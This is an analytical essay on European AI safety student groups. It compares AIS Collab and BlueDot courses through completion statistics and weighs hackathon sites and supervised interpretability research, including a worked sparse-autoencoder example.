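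AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), has made this sharing permanent. It appears to have grown out of AIS Collab Germany. For the spring 2025 round, it asked organisers to join a coordination call, advertise locally, provide facilitators, and hold one-to-one conversations with engaged participants afterwards. Providing facilitators became optional by that summer. By the following winter, the central team was also handling applications and scheduling, and organisers mainly had to advertise the form and suggest facilitators.

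This saves a small group a lot of work. AI Safety Collab estimated that organisers would need 2 to 10 hours a week before the January deadline and at most 3 hours a week during the course. For an organiser who signed up when the call went out on 19 December, that comes to about 50 hours at most. The time is also easier to plan, since most of it falls before the course begins.

The cohorts may not be very local. In winter 2023, AIS Collab Germany had about ten online groups and only two to four that met in person. In summer 2024, it had eight online groups and one in person. Students in towns without a group could therefore take part, but many participants never met their cohort in person. When taught online, the course resembles BlueDot's, so an organiser could reasonably consider sending people there instead.

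### The Collab from 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, Evander H. and colleagues planned eight weeks of discussion in groups of 5 to 10, followed by an optional four-week project competition. They offered a choice of the Atlas, BlueDot's materials or the Center for AI Safety's curriculum. When the round opened on 31 March, the technical track used the Atlas and the policy track used BlueDot's materials. The summer round kept the same structure and ran from 4 August to 27 October.

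The winter round was much shorter. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) announced an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, from 26 January to 1 March 2026. The announcement included no project phase, and everyone would use a selection called "Atlas Fundamentals". The discussion part was half as long as before and had as many weekly meetings as Safe AI Lausanne's fellowship that spring.

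The next round on record, the Better Futures Fellowship, is for a different audience. It runs from 31 August to 1 November 2026 and covers how to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives. ENAIS (2026) told applicants in *Applications Open* that it was "not an introductory AI-safety course" and that they needed relevant background. Participants spend five weeks in discussion groups of about four to eight, then each must produce a piece of research or field-building work over four weeks. AIS Collab (2026) presented the fellowship as a pilot for people who might change the focus of their careers.

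The Collab may run introductory courses again, so it hasn't necessarily abandoned beginners. It has grown. *Better Futures Fellowship*, the Collab's page for the programme, reports 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over 11 rounds of various courses, but doesn't give a total for how many people finished.

### How many people finish

The broadest count for student groups is still the 162 course completions in the Netherlands that HenningB and Herbert reported in November 2023. That count is now three years old, and there seems to be no later one for the same five cities. It can't be converted into a completion rate without the number of people who started.

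Groningen's share of the total, 40 completions, is also hard to reconcile with AISIG's own 2024 statement that it had taught "40+" students over the previous two years. The second year's course had only just begun when HenningB and Herbert published their count, so if 40 people had already finished, the second year should have brought the total well above 40. The group may have been rounding down, or the earlier count may have included people who had just enrolled. The Dutch figures are best treated as approximate.

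AIS Collab Germany recorded much more, including how many applicants never came.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 | 372 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 | Not published |
| Completed | 30 | 38 | Not published |
| Completions as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% | – |
| Completions as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% | – |
| Attendance in the first week | About 90% | About 78% | – |
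| Attendance in the last week | About 40% | About 48% | – |
| Moderators (facilitators) | 16 | 9 | Not published |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 | Not published |
| Survey replies | About 18 | About 8 | – |

The completion rate depends heavily on whom organisers count as having started. In winter 2023, 30 people completed the course, which was 25% of the 118 applicants but 48% of the 63 people who attended at least once. In summer 2024, 46% of applicants and 63% of attendees completed it. Organisers need the applicant rate to work out how many people to recruit, but the attendee rate is better for judging whether the sessions held people's interest.

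The summer round did better on both rates. About half of the improvement in the rate for applicants came from fewer no-shows, which fell from 47% to 28% of applicants, and the other half came from keeping more of the people who turned up. But with only about 60 people in each round, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 48% and 63% about one time in twelve.

AI Safety Collab advertised a 63% completion rate from "previous iterations" when it invited groups to its summer 2025 round. That matches the rate among people who attended the German summer round. Across both German rounds, 55% of attendees and 34% of applicants finished. In its winter 2026 announcement, AI Safety Collab gave a rate of 54% for "recent cohorts" without stating whether this was a share of applicants or of attendees.

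Weekly attendance fell steadily in winter, from about 90% to about 40% by week 8. In summer it dropped from about 78% to 38% in weeks 6 and 7, then recovered to 48%. These must be percentages of the people who attended at least once, because far fewer than 90% of the 118 applicants ever came. By the end of the winter round, about 25 people were attending in 12 to 14 groups. Unless the organisers merged some groups, a typical discussion had two participants and a moderator.

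Attendance also suggests that the organisers were lenient about completion. In the summer round, about 23 people came in each of weeks 6 and 7 and about 29 came in the last week, yet 38 completed the course. Even if nobody else attended, those 38 people came to no more than two of these three sessions on average, and some probably missed earlier sessions too. They are therefore unlikely to have all attended 80% of the sessions, as CeSIA's certificate requires. Hardly any of them submitted a project either.

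The organisers estimated that each completion took 9 to 10 hours of organisational work, which they considered similar to other introductory programmes. For 68 completions, that is 610 to 680 hours, or around five hours for each person who attended at least once. The estimate looks low if it includes all of the moderators' time. The two rounds had 25 moderators, and if each had worked the five hours a week that BlueDot expected, moderation alone would have taken 1,000 hours. Either the German moderators prepared much less or the estimate leaves out some of their preparation.

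In spring 2025, the programme became international and attracted 372 applicants. The organisers accepted 312 and put 236 in groups. They counted all 236 as "active", whereas in earlier rounds they had counted only people who had attended a session. This change undermines their claim that the share of accepted applicants who became active rose from 73% to 76%. The intake had 4.5 times as many applicants as the previous one and about four times as many active participants, though the organisers described it as about five times as large. The change of definition also affects the comparison of active participants.

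Most of this growth can't have come from German student groups. London had the most participants, with 32, followed by Paris with 15 and Berlin with 12. Moscow had ten and Bengaluru had nine. CeSIA counts participants in more than 30 countries, and its list of groups that have taught the course through the Collab includes one in London and one for Russian speakers. The Collab's totals are therefore of limited use for estimating how many students take a course at a continental university.

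### The German surveys

AIS Collab Germany also asked participants how the course had affected them. In winter 2023, about half said that they would not have engaged with AI safety without it. In summer 2024, a quarter said so. In both rounds, about a quarter planned or wanted to explore a career in the field.

These percentages are based on replies from about 18 of the 63 participants in winter and about 8 of the 60 in summer, so "25%" in summer may mean two people. The average ratings of 4.125 out of 5 for moderators and 9.125 out of 10 for the sense of community are consistent with exactly eight summer replies, because both are whole numbers divided by eight.

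Two positive answers out of eight would be compatible with a true share from about 3% to 65% even if the eight respondents had been a random sample. They were not, because the organisers sent the main survey at the end of the course, when many people had already left, and those who enjoyed it were probably more willing to reply. The apparent fall from 50% to 25% in the share of people who would not otherwise have engaged is just as uncertain, because it compares about nine people with about two.

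The wording is also a problem, because people who say they would not have come across AI safety otherwise are guessing. They might have seen a BlueDot advertisement a month later. Career plans at the end of a course are also a weak guide to later careers. The organisers called the results "indicative rather than definitive" and recommended a follow-up survey after three months, which would help if enough people answered it.

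In its publicity for 2025, the Collab reported an average satisfaction rating of 8.9 out of 10. When German participants were asked whether they would recommend the course to a peer, the averages were lower, at about 7.8 and 7. The only 8.9 in the German results is the winter score for the feeling of community. The Collab may have used other data, but comparing courses by their ratings requires knowing which question participants were asked.

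### Shorter, stricter or more selective

A shorter course would almost certainly have a higher completion rate, even if it were no better. If attendance in the German winter round fell evenly from 90% in week 1 to 40% in week 8, it would have been about 69% in week 4. Had the course ended then, the organisers could have reported much better attendance at the final session even though nobody had stayed longer. The Collab's 54% dates from before it moved to four weeks, so a higher figure for the winter 2026 round would not by itself show that the new format worked.

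The stronger reason for a short course is that it requires less commitment. Five weeks fit between exam periods, and students who would never sign up for twelve might try it. Organisers could also use the orientation week to find out who won't attend before the groups settle. But participants lose half of the discussions, and with them much of the chance to question the readings. A group that offers the short version also needs something for people to do next, which the Dutch organisers already lacked in 2023.

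AIS Collab Germany recommended the opposite approach: compulsory exercises, a final quiz or exam, a compulsory project with a small prize, and stricter conditions for the certificate. Participants would get more practice using the ideas, the certificate would mean more, and organisers would have some evidence of what people had learned, which attendance doesn't provide.

Making the project compulsory could cause people to leave the course. When it was optional, fewer than 7 of the 123 people who attended submitted one. A requirement might persuade more people to do it, but if it didn't, the completion rate would fall sharply. Exercises are a safer place to start, particularly if facilitators use session time for them or drop some of the reading. Safe AI Lausanne, by contrast, set no homework. The Better Futures Fellowship can require a project more easily because it selects people who already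 know the field.

Stricter screening would reduce no-shows. There were 55 in winter 2023, and empty places make a discussion worse for those who do come. But screening can raise the completion rate while reducing the number of people who complete the course. Suppose the organisers had rejected half of that winter's 118 applicants, turning away 40 who never came and 19 who did, including 5 of the 30 who finished. The completion rate would have risen from 25% (30 of 118) to 42% (25 of 59), but five fewer people would have finished.

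It is also hard to predict from an application form who will stay. Selecting confident applications may favour students who have already read about AI safety and so need an introductory course least. The German organisers' more modest suggestions, such as being clear about the weekly workload and asking when people are free, would prevent some no-shows without anyone having to judge applicants' promise. Organisers could test these suggestions with little effort by recording, in every round, how many people applied, received a place, attended at least once and finished.

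## Local course or central online course

A group that finds this work too much could stop teaching and send newcomers to BlueDot Impact, which already runs free online courses with paid staff and facilitators. *Why not just send people to Bluedot (FBB#4)* (gergo, 2025) reports that organisers who plan a local course often hear this advice. Gergo had heard it from grantmakers and experienced organisers, and considers it one of the "most harmful-yet-widespread memes in the community" because it discourages people from starting anything. He has a stake in the question, since he helped build AI Safety Hungary and a marketing service for groups like it.

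His claim is narrower than his title. He thinks most people should still send newcomers to BlueDot unless a local group can serve them adequately. The dispute is about whether volunteers should try to build such groups.

### Rejections and deadlines

In March 2025, BlueDot accepted 47% of applicants to its governance course and 28% to its alignment course. It accepted a majority only for its five-day introductory course, at roughly 60–70%. gergo argues that BlueDot will overlook a growing number of promising people as applications increase. Adam, who works at BlueDot, told him that he had also been excited about some of the applicants they rejected. Adam said they often missed people who were bad at written applications, and accepted some of them on the third or fourth attempt.

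A low acceptance rate doesn't show how many good applicants BlueDot rejects. If its staff mostly choose well, a local course that takes everyone else will teach people who are less likely to enter the field. One reader of the post objected that quality matters more than numbers, and valued local groups more for what organisers know about people's potential. gergo agreed about quality but replied that broad recruitment brings in some exceptional people along with the rest. That only helps if organisers notice them, which is easier for organisers than for BlueDot's staff because they can watch someone argue for several weeks instead of judging an application form.

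BlueDot Impact still rejects more than half of applications to the course where most people start, according to its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*. It looks for applicants who are already taking action, and asks them to consider whether they will act fully on the course within six months. A second-year student who is only curious would have to say no. This makes the case for local courses stronger than it was in 2025, at least for students who haven't decided what to do.

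Applicants rejected by BlueDot can still read the material, which is free online, but they miss the discussions and easy access to BlueDot's network. They can also organise their own discussions, which don't have to be local. Dillan, in *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, announced two Zoom groups for August and September 2026 after failing to get into a cohort, partly to practise facilitating.

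The argument about deadlines is weaker than it was in early 2025, when BlueDot Impact ran each technical or policy course only about once every three months and someone who just missed a deadline could wait several months. BlueDot started monthly courses later that year, and all four of its courses had a deadline in November 2026. The courses are also shorter. The governance course took 12 weeks in March 2025, while *Frontier AI Governance* takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. A student who misses the deadline for a university group's course, which may start once or twice a year, now probably waits longer than one who misses a BlueDot deadline.

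### Scale and teaching

BlueDot has trained 12,000 people. The total was about 3,500 at the end of 2024, if the figures in its published history are running totals. A job advertisement from the recruiter Jack and Jill, *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, gave a target of more than 10,000 participants a year, up from 3,000.

At that size, small improvements save a lot of work. BlueDot Impact told job applicants that an AI tool had cut the time to review 1,000 applications from ten working days to two. The tool is free for others to use, but a group with 80 applicants would save less than a day.

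Gergo's answer to this objection is central operations. He notes that AIS Collab had served about 400 participants for the price of a premium Zoom account, and concludes that it was more cost-effective than BlueDot, though with a much smaller impact. But his comparison leaves out volunteers' time, which students could have spent on research.

Teaching quality is also harder to guarantee without money. BlueDot Impact now pays facilitators $250 per session and, in *Facilitator*, asks for knowledge well beyond the curriculum. Volunteers' knowledge varies much more, and even gergo expects local courses to run less smoothly.

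Local groups can use BlueDot's readings, so theirs needn't be any worse. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses 2026* lets groups copy reading lists, exercises, discussion documents and facilitator training materials without asking, provided they credit BlueDot and don't present the course as BlueDot's. A group with especially talented participants can apply for money for a venue, snacks or a stipend. BlueDot won't train the facilitators or host the software, and people who take a local version aren't guaranteed a place on the central one.

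Earlier in 2026, BlueDot Impact also offered official cohorts in particular cities. It would pay a suitable local facilitator its normal rate, but participants had to pass its usual admissions process, and a cohort could run only if enough did. This format could have combined expert teaching with in-person meetings. The option no longer appears in the current guidance, which leaves groups with free materials and perhaps a grant.

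### What organisers learn and start

Established organisations have few junior jobs and not enough people to manage new staff. Running a course gives students experience managing a project and working with people, which they can show to employers. gergo admits that this is less useful to someone confident they want to do research.

*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, written in early 2025, observes that the most impactful careers to come out of groups have often been the organisers' own. That could mean that organising develops people, which would favour running a course locally, or just that the most committed students volunteer to organise. The post also advises organisers to protect their research time and choose activities that support it, such as a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway. Running an eight-week beginners' course fits that advice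 poorly.

Groups also produce new organisations, and gergo lists more than a dozen examples. Besides CeSIA, the French group EffiSciences gave rise to ML4Good, which runs technical bootcamps. A former director of EA Switzerland conceived the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, which became the research fellowship Pivotal, and gergo traces AIS Collab to a group in Stockholm. Outside continental Europe, student groups at Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech started SPAR, a programme that matches people with research mentors. The research training programme MATS grew out of the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, and BlueDot came from EA Cambridge.

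The list shows that a local group can grow into something much larger, but it leaves out groups that faded or stayed small, so it can't show how often this happens. Several of the founders worked through EA chapters or national bodies rather than student courses. gergo says his team needed to run a national group "in a professional capacity" before it could start its later projects. Volunteers with a weekly class have much less time for that kind of work. A group could also send its beginners to BlueDot and start on a new project straight away.

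Dewi, who replied to the post on BlueDot's behalf, agreed with much of it and didn't defend the advice to leave teaching to BlueDot. Dewi thought it was a mistake to avoid a problem because someone else was working on it. BlueDot was then a six-person team, and Dewi thought a rival would push it to improve, as Adidas and Puma had pushed each other. BlueDot has since raised $71 million in total and plans to grow to 50 staff, so a student group is now even less likely to be that rival. Dewi also suggested looking for unsolved problems in how people enter the field, which is more realistic for volunteers.

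### Meeting in person

The best reason for a local course is that participants meet in person. gergo thinks that seeing others who work on the problem keeps people motivated, and that a local organiser can introduce them to nearby employers and researchers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya reports a 2023 survey in which 25% of 329 respondents named a university group among their four main career influences, while 2% named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Asya works for Coefficient Giving, which funds university groups and BlueDot. Asya warns that the sample was not representative and mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. The survey is therefore weak evidence about BlueDot's present courses.

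Much of this benefit doesn't depend on teaching. One of gergo's examples is a coworking office run by EA Netherlands, which helped the founders of the research organisation Timaeus start working together in Amsterdam. Another reader of his post argued that technical AI safety isn't a local problem, so people should fill gaps in the field instead of copying BlueDot in each city. The reader suggested that they could still meet informally for company. Members of a student group could take BlueDot's course and have dinner together every week.

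A local course gives people a reason to keep coming back and suits students who dislike learning online. Another commenter added that a class at a university can make the subject more respectable there. But these advantages disappear when the local cohort meets on Zoom, as most of the German cohorts did.

gergo advises student organisers not to recruit someone over 30 who would be the only professional in the cohort. He thinks a local group is adequate if its organiser can give good career advice, the course is run well enough not to put professionals off, and the other members have similar backgrounds. Few student groups would meet all these conditions for an experienced engineer.

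### If there is little time

Some people in the field expect AI to take over most safety research within a few years, which would leave new groups little time to train anyone. *The short timelines strategy* recommends that groups focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, and run selective programmes and small gatherings for them. For groups that followed this strategy from early 2025, those two or three years end in 2027 or early 2028.

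A commenter replied that undergraduates are often the better choice over such a short period, since people with little experience have produced some of the best work. The discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes a similar reply, that even some university students do useful work less than a year after first getting involved. If so, a course can still be worthwhile, but a group that needs two years to become competent may not be. gergo expects organisers to move from recruitment to public communication and coordination as AGI gets closer, and thinks they need experience running ordinary activities first. This is a stronger reason to keep existing groups going than to found new ones late.

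### Two people in Groningen

Suppose a master's student in Groningen who knows some machine learning and a 35-year-old software engineer in the same city both want to learn about AI safety. The table applies if AISIG, the student group there, still teaches in person as it did in 2024–25.

| Consideration | Master's student | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of rejection | Apply to both, since AISIG also selects | BlueDot first, AISIG as a fallback |
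| Start date | Usually BlueDot, which has monthly deadlines | BlueDot, in one week or part-time |
| Cost of a place | AISIG, if it is running a cohort anyway | BlueDot, because AISIG would have to adapt its course |
| Facilitation | BlueDot, unless AISIG's facilitator works in the field | BlueDot |
| Other participants | AISIG, which has taught bachelor's to PhD students | BlueDot, which has more professionals |
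| Organising skills | AISIG, with a chance to facilitate the next course | Neither, if work has already taught them |
| Contact in person | AISIG | AISIG's talks rather than its course |
| Little time left | BlueDot's intensive course, then research | BlueDot, then a job or project |

A student should probably take the local course if one starts soon. Students meet people at their university through the weekly meetings, and AISIG also holds a question-and-answer session and networking event with AI safety experts. BlueDot Impact's technical course would be a good next step, because BlueDot's intended participants include people who have come through a university group. A student who graduates in a few months and already wants to do research should skip the local course and apply to BlueDot's technical course.

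For the engineer, BlueDot is the better choice in almost every respect. Its technical course is partly for software engineers who find the field academic and hard to enter from industry, and it offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving a job. The engineer could meet other professionals elsewhere in the Netherlands. For example, 37 people signed up for the *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, which BlueDot held jointly with EA Netherlands and the new Dutch Network for AI Safety. After the course, the engineer might facilitate AISIG's technical cohort, which would help with the group's shortage of experience.

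### Sending similar people each way

BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. A local group with a lower figure wouldn't necessarily be teaching worse, because BlueDot selects people who are already applying for jobs and building things. A fair comparison would randomly assign applicants willing to take either course, then ask all of them a year later what they are doing, including those who dropped out. A third group could take BlueDot's course and join the local group only for dinners and talks, to separate the effect of social contact from that of local teaching.

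Even the simpler version would need about 250 people on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 25% of people on one route and 15% on the other found relevant work. To reach that number, even the Dutch groups together would have to pool several years of applicants. BlueDot could start with a smaller test of gergo's first argument by offering a place on a local course to a random half of the Dutch applicants it had narrowly rejected, and following both halves.

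## Hackathons, technical workshops and supervised research

Most students who take a local course or BlueDot's finish it having read and discussed a lot but built very little. Practical work can then take three forms. In a technical workshop, people learn a method through exercises with known answers. In a hackathon, teams spend a weekend building their own project. In supervised research, a student works on an open question for weeks or months with regular advice from a researcher.

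Workshop participants usually need to know how to program and must set aside a few full days. The group needs exercises and at least one person who can help participants debug their code. Exercises are easier to find than helpers because ARENA, a London programme that trains research engineers, publishes its own online. In these exercises, learners build a small language model and then look for the parts that carry out a particular task.

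University staff can offer more than volunteers can. The A2S2 Seasonal School, the Danish winter school of January 2026, aimed for 35 to 40 PhD students, advanced master's students and early-career researchers. It combined lectures on training, attacking and evaluating language models with group projects, and used mental health as its main example. Its 2.5 ECTS credits correspond to 60 to 75 hours of work, which few volunteers could set and mark. That is about twice what fits into four days, so participants presumably had to prepare beforehand or write something up afterwards.

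A hackathon requires less knowledge, and the group mainly has to find a room and feed people for a weekend. Supervised research is the most demanding format. The student needs a solid technical background and several free hours every week, and the group needs a supervisor, whom it usually can't pay.

### How a local hackathon site works

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that works mainly online, was involved in all four hackathons in the table below. Apart usually sets the theme, prepares starting materials, finds speakers and judges, and offers the prizes, while a local group provides a room, food and help finding a team.

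In November 2022, *Join the interpretability research hackathon* invited people to take part online or at sites in Aarhus (Denmark), London and Tallinn. Teams of one to six had from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon to write a report, and could start from code the organisers had prepared. Participants in the previous hackathon had worked an average of 17 hours.

Participants in EA Lausanne's *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon* at EPFL registered twice, once with the local organisers, who used the registrations to form teams, and once with Apart, which gave each team $400 of cloud computing. The weekend began with an explanation of the theme and a talk by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each team had to submit a report by Sunday evening. The organisers also recommended publishing the code, and teams could add a short video and a list of the prompts they had given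 AI models. Policy briefs counted as projects, so a team without a programmer could take part.

AI Safety Saarland's *AI Security Hackathon* had the same double registration. The student group had launched only that autumn, but it joined an event with more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups, which Apart Research called the biggest AI safety hackathon to date. AI Safety Berlin, a city network rather than a student group, hosted its *AI Manipulation Hackathon* in rooms lent by a coworking space. People could work alone, with a remote team or with others at the site.

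Entrepreneur First, which invests in new companies, ran an *AI Safety Hackathon* in Delft that was more like a start-up competition. It offered 40 places and asked teams for a business proposal as well as a prototype. The jury included a safety researcher from DeepMind and an AI policy expert from the Dutch economics ministry. Entrepreneur First named Apart and TU Delft as partners, but not the student group.

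| Site | Date | Theme | On site | For the best teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft | 11–12 November 2023 | Language models, cyber defence, interpretability, evaluation | Campus venue, food, mentors, jury | Three to six months of mentoring from Apart |
| Lausanne | 31 October–2 November 2025 | Forecasting AI progress | Room at EPFL, mentors, drinks and snacks | Not known |
| Saarland | 21–23 November 2025 | Defences against AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks | Pizza and snacks, help forming teams | Share of $10,000, a week at BlueDot's incubator in London |
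| Berlin | 9–11 January 2026 | Manipulation by AI systems | Coworking space, food | Share of $2,000, a chance to present at a workshop in Paris |

Groups that don't focus on AI safety can also host hackathons. In *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*, 42AI, an AI club at the Paris coding school 42, describes running a site for another Apart event. Five teams at the site submitted projects.

Central judging spares organisers a job that many couldn't do well. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for more than 40 judges to score projects on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, and for reviewers to check submissions for dangerous information before anyone published them. A student organiser in Saarbrücken could hardly be expected to recognise which details of a DNA-screening project might help someone make a weapon.

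Hackathon attendance was uneven across the five Dutch groups by November 2023. HenningB and Herbert counted 74 attendances, 55 of them from Delft's group. Delft's figure may include people from Entrepreneur First's event, which ended nine days before the count was published. The other four groups had only 19 attendances between them, with none from Utrecht, although 114 people had completed their courses.

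### What a site costs and adds

Two organisers' accounts give costs for Latin American sites of an Apart hackathon in June 2026. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* puts the total at about $3,430 for 33 people, or $104 each. Nearly half went on food and $528 on renting a house. AI Safety México spent less, about $35 per person across two cities, because universities and public bodies lent it rooms. A European student group can often book a seminar room for free, so its main expense is probably food too.

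Neither budget includes the organisers' time. In Bogotá, one person did most of the preparation over six weeks, alongside a full-time job, and considered organiser time a tighter limit than money or talent. Mexico's team of six prepared for three months. Organisers also have to estimate attendance to order food. In Mexico, 65 of the 106 people who registered came. At the same rate, Berlin's 23 registrations would have meant about 14 participants.

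The main benefit of an in-person site may be that more people finish. By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports, roughly one report for every ten people. If a typical team had three members, about 30% of participants were on a team that submitted a report. In Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report, and Mexico's sites produced 19 projects from 65 people. Working alongside others probably helps, but people who travel to a site for a weekend are also more committed than those who sign up online. The overall figure may also include many people who never started.

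Participants can finish a project without learning to do research. AI Safety México found that many participants arrived expecting to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards a question they could answer. Advertising for some European sites encouraged the same expectation. Saarland's organisers asked for "real MVPs" (minimum viable products, or basic working versions), and Delft teams had to write a business proposal. A working demonstration can show that a defence is possible, but researchers also want to know how often it fails and whether a simpler one works as well.

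The best teams can join Apart's Studio for four to six weeks to turn their weekend's work into a research proposal, and then a fellowship of four to six months to turn the proposal into a paper. Only 45 hackathon participants entered the Studio in its first year. Lausanne AI Alignment offered a quicker route to publication at an earlier event, the *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*. It told participants that they could become co-authors of a large report on the risks of multi-agent AI systems if their demonstration of a failure fitted into it.

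### The Turing Seminar hackathon

On the same weekend as the Delft event, EffiSciences ran a hackathon in Paris to close the Turing Seminar, an academic course at two of the écoles normales supérieures inspired by AGI Safety Fundamentals. Unlike most people at a public hackathon, all 44 participants had just spent weeks studying AI safety. They submitted 28 projects.

Even so, most of them spent the time reading and writing. EffiSciences described 27 of the projects, and only three appear to have involved an experiment or data analysis. The others were mainly summaries of papers, reviews of regulations and critiques of companies' safety plans, along with a short story about a deceptive AI. This may be a sensible use of two days. Gabriel Ben Zenou and Joachim Collin criticised the organiser's sceptical view of interpretability, and the organiser replied in the comments on their document, a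 response few students get from someone whose argument they have criticised.

David Heurtel-Depeiges completed the most technical project, in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a neural network performs. An image-recognition network contains many units called neurons, which are more or less active depending on the picture. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one thing, such as fur or wheels, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across several of them.

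Dictionary learning is an attempt to separate the concepts again. Anthropic had published a version for a small language model only the month before, and Heurtel-Depeiges adapted it to a vision network. In Anthropic's method, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder on the activity of the first. If x is the list of neuron activations for one input, the autoencoder turns it into a longer list of "features", f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

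f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is large when the rebuilt activations x̂ differ from the real ones. The second is large when many features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each input accurately with only a few features. For a network with 500 neurons, it might have 4,000 features, with perhaps 20 active for any one picture. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for a single concept.

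Heurtel-Depeiges found 46 of 100 random features to be "interpretable and monosemantic", meaning that each seemed to respond to one recognisable thing, compared with 2 of 100 random neurons. Allowing for sampling error, the true shares would be around 37–56% for features and below about 7% for neurons, so chance can't explain the difference.

The features' labels are harder to verify. Heurtel-Depeiges labelled one feature as pointy objects with a metallic look. A reader of EffiSciences' write-up studied the same images and thought the feature responded only to an array of such objects close together. The reader predicted that, if so, the throne of swords in *Game of Thrones* should activate it. The reader also proposed testing labels by giving the description to a vision model, asking it which random pictures fit, and comparing its choices with the pictures that activate the feature. Asking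 for a score from 0 to 4 would also reveal labels that fit only the strongest activations.

Counting interpretable features has other limits. People who expect features to make more sense than neurons may judge them more generously, so the person judging shouldn't know which is which. The count also doesn't show whether the network uses these features to recognise anything. A researcher could test that by switching one off and seeing whether the network's answers change. Even if the method works on pictures, it might not find deception in a language model, which is the application that matters most for safety. Still, adapting a month-old method and getting a clear first result in a weekend is a lot for one student.

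### The gap after the course

In autumn 2023, as they started their national forum, organisers of the Dutch groups answered a survey about their problems. HenningB and Herbert published an unranked list of ten bottlenecks. Four affect anyone who has just finished a course: no clear next step, too few academics who offer or support projects, too few practical projects and too few jobs, both in the Netherlands and abroad. The organisers also wanted more organisational capacity, better coordination, more sharing of opportunities between groups and a common view of how their work would reduce risk. The other two concerned public awareness and the media, where they thought catastrophic risk was a taboo subject.

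The four shortages reinforce each other. A student who has read about AI safety for eight weeks can't easily judge whether a project is worth three months of work, so students need mentors to help them find good projects. Mentors are mostly people with jobs in the field, and those jobs are also scarce. The list is biased because it came from people who ran groups. Independent researchers and policy groups did not attend the forum, and nobody surveyed the students who finished a course and then drifted away, who might have said they were just busy.

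The organisers voted for three objectives. By the middle of 2024, they would test three activities for people who had finished a course, such as a mentorship programme, and hold a national event for at least 200 people. By the end of March, they would have a strategy for approaching established academics. The forum's working groups were supposed to carry out this work, but they never started because members had no time.

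Many of the student groups depended on volunteers who were already recruiting for and running courses. Each objective would have added to their work, and a mentorship programme needs attention for months after its launch. The forum was looking for extra staff time but hadn't found it. The plan probably failed so early because it was meant to fix a shortage of capacity but required more of it. A hackathon avoids this problem because Apart does much of the work, but participants face the same gap once it ends.

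### Supervised research in Amsterdam

The University of Amsterdam's *Local AI Initiatives* describes the Amsterdam group's plan for a research group whose members would receive mentorship and feedback and have opportunities to publish. In September 2024, Stoop reported that the Amsterdam group already gave AI students research support and hoped to start a mentoring programme pairing them with experienced researchers. Bereska, the co-founder, thought students needed this help partly because the research can be ethically awkward. For example, studying how a model misleads people may require working with a model that is good at misleading them.

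By early 2026, the group had a small team of AI master's students working on mechanistic interpretability. AI Safety Amsterdam names Leon Eshuijs as their supervisor on its home page but still names Bereska in its description of the group's activities. Most likely, Eshuijs took over and nobody updated the description.

*Leon Eshuijs CV* shows that the students' supervisor has a background close to their own. Eshuijs studied AI at the University of Amsterdam and started a PhD at the city's Vrije Universiteit in October 2023. In 2024, Eshuijs joined an online Apart hackathon on detecting deception and a volunteer research team that studied how networks similar to language models solve mazes. A 2025 conference paper by Eshuijs and two colleagues used interpretability to investigate the shortcuts models take when classifying text. The students therefore have a supervisor who publishes in the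 field but still has a PhD to finish.

The team has not yet announced any results. In June 2026, AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* listed one research output, the interpretability project, which was marked "in progress". The group invited PhD students, professors and people from industry to propose projects, and offered to find students and coordinate the projects for them. Students could join an existing team or propose their own idea. This is close to the mentoring programme Bereska had hoped for, but the page listed only one supervisor, Eshuijs.

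The missing publications are weak evidence against the projects, because a master's project lasts a few months and most never become papers. Students can learn how to run an experiment even from one that produces no useful result. But outsiders cannot check whether they did, and even a short report on what the first team tried would help a group recruit more supervisors.

### Theses and new academic mentors

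A master's thesis is probably the most practical way to address the gap, because students have to write one anyway and many academics already supervise them. The student group only has to connect students with supervisors. AI Safety Amsterdam offers supervision for theses on AI safety, and Bereska's record suggests that one willing researcher can do a lot.

Bereska, in *academic*, lists 19 students he had supervised or co-supervised by summer 2024. Nine worked on interpretability or the behaviour of language models, and nearly all the rest on medical applications. All nine started in November 2023 or later, within a year of the safety group's founding. The list shows that a PhD student can give several master's students the chance to work on a topic within a short time, but not how many of them found him through the group. Bereska may also have changed direction for reasons unrelated to the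 group.

Some of the nine projects were small enough for a beginner. Amir Sahrani spent March and April 2024 studying how a transformer, the type of network behind language models, performs a sorting task. Sorting suits a first project because the student knows the right answer and can check a proposed explanation against it. Thijmen Nijdam used sparse autoencoders on a network trained on the board game Othello. Kieron Kretschmar began a longer project in January 2024, a full thesis on how language models represent truth, which Bereska supervised with the research group Cadenza Labs. Outside partners like this can also make a group less dependent on one academic.

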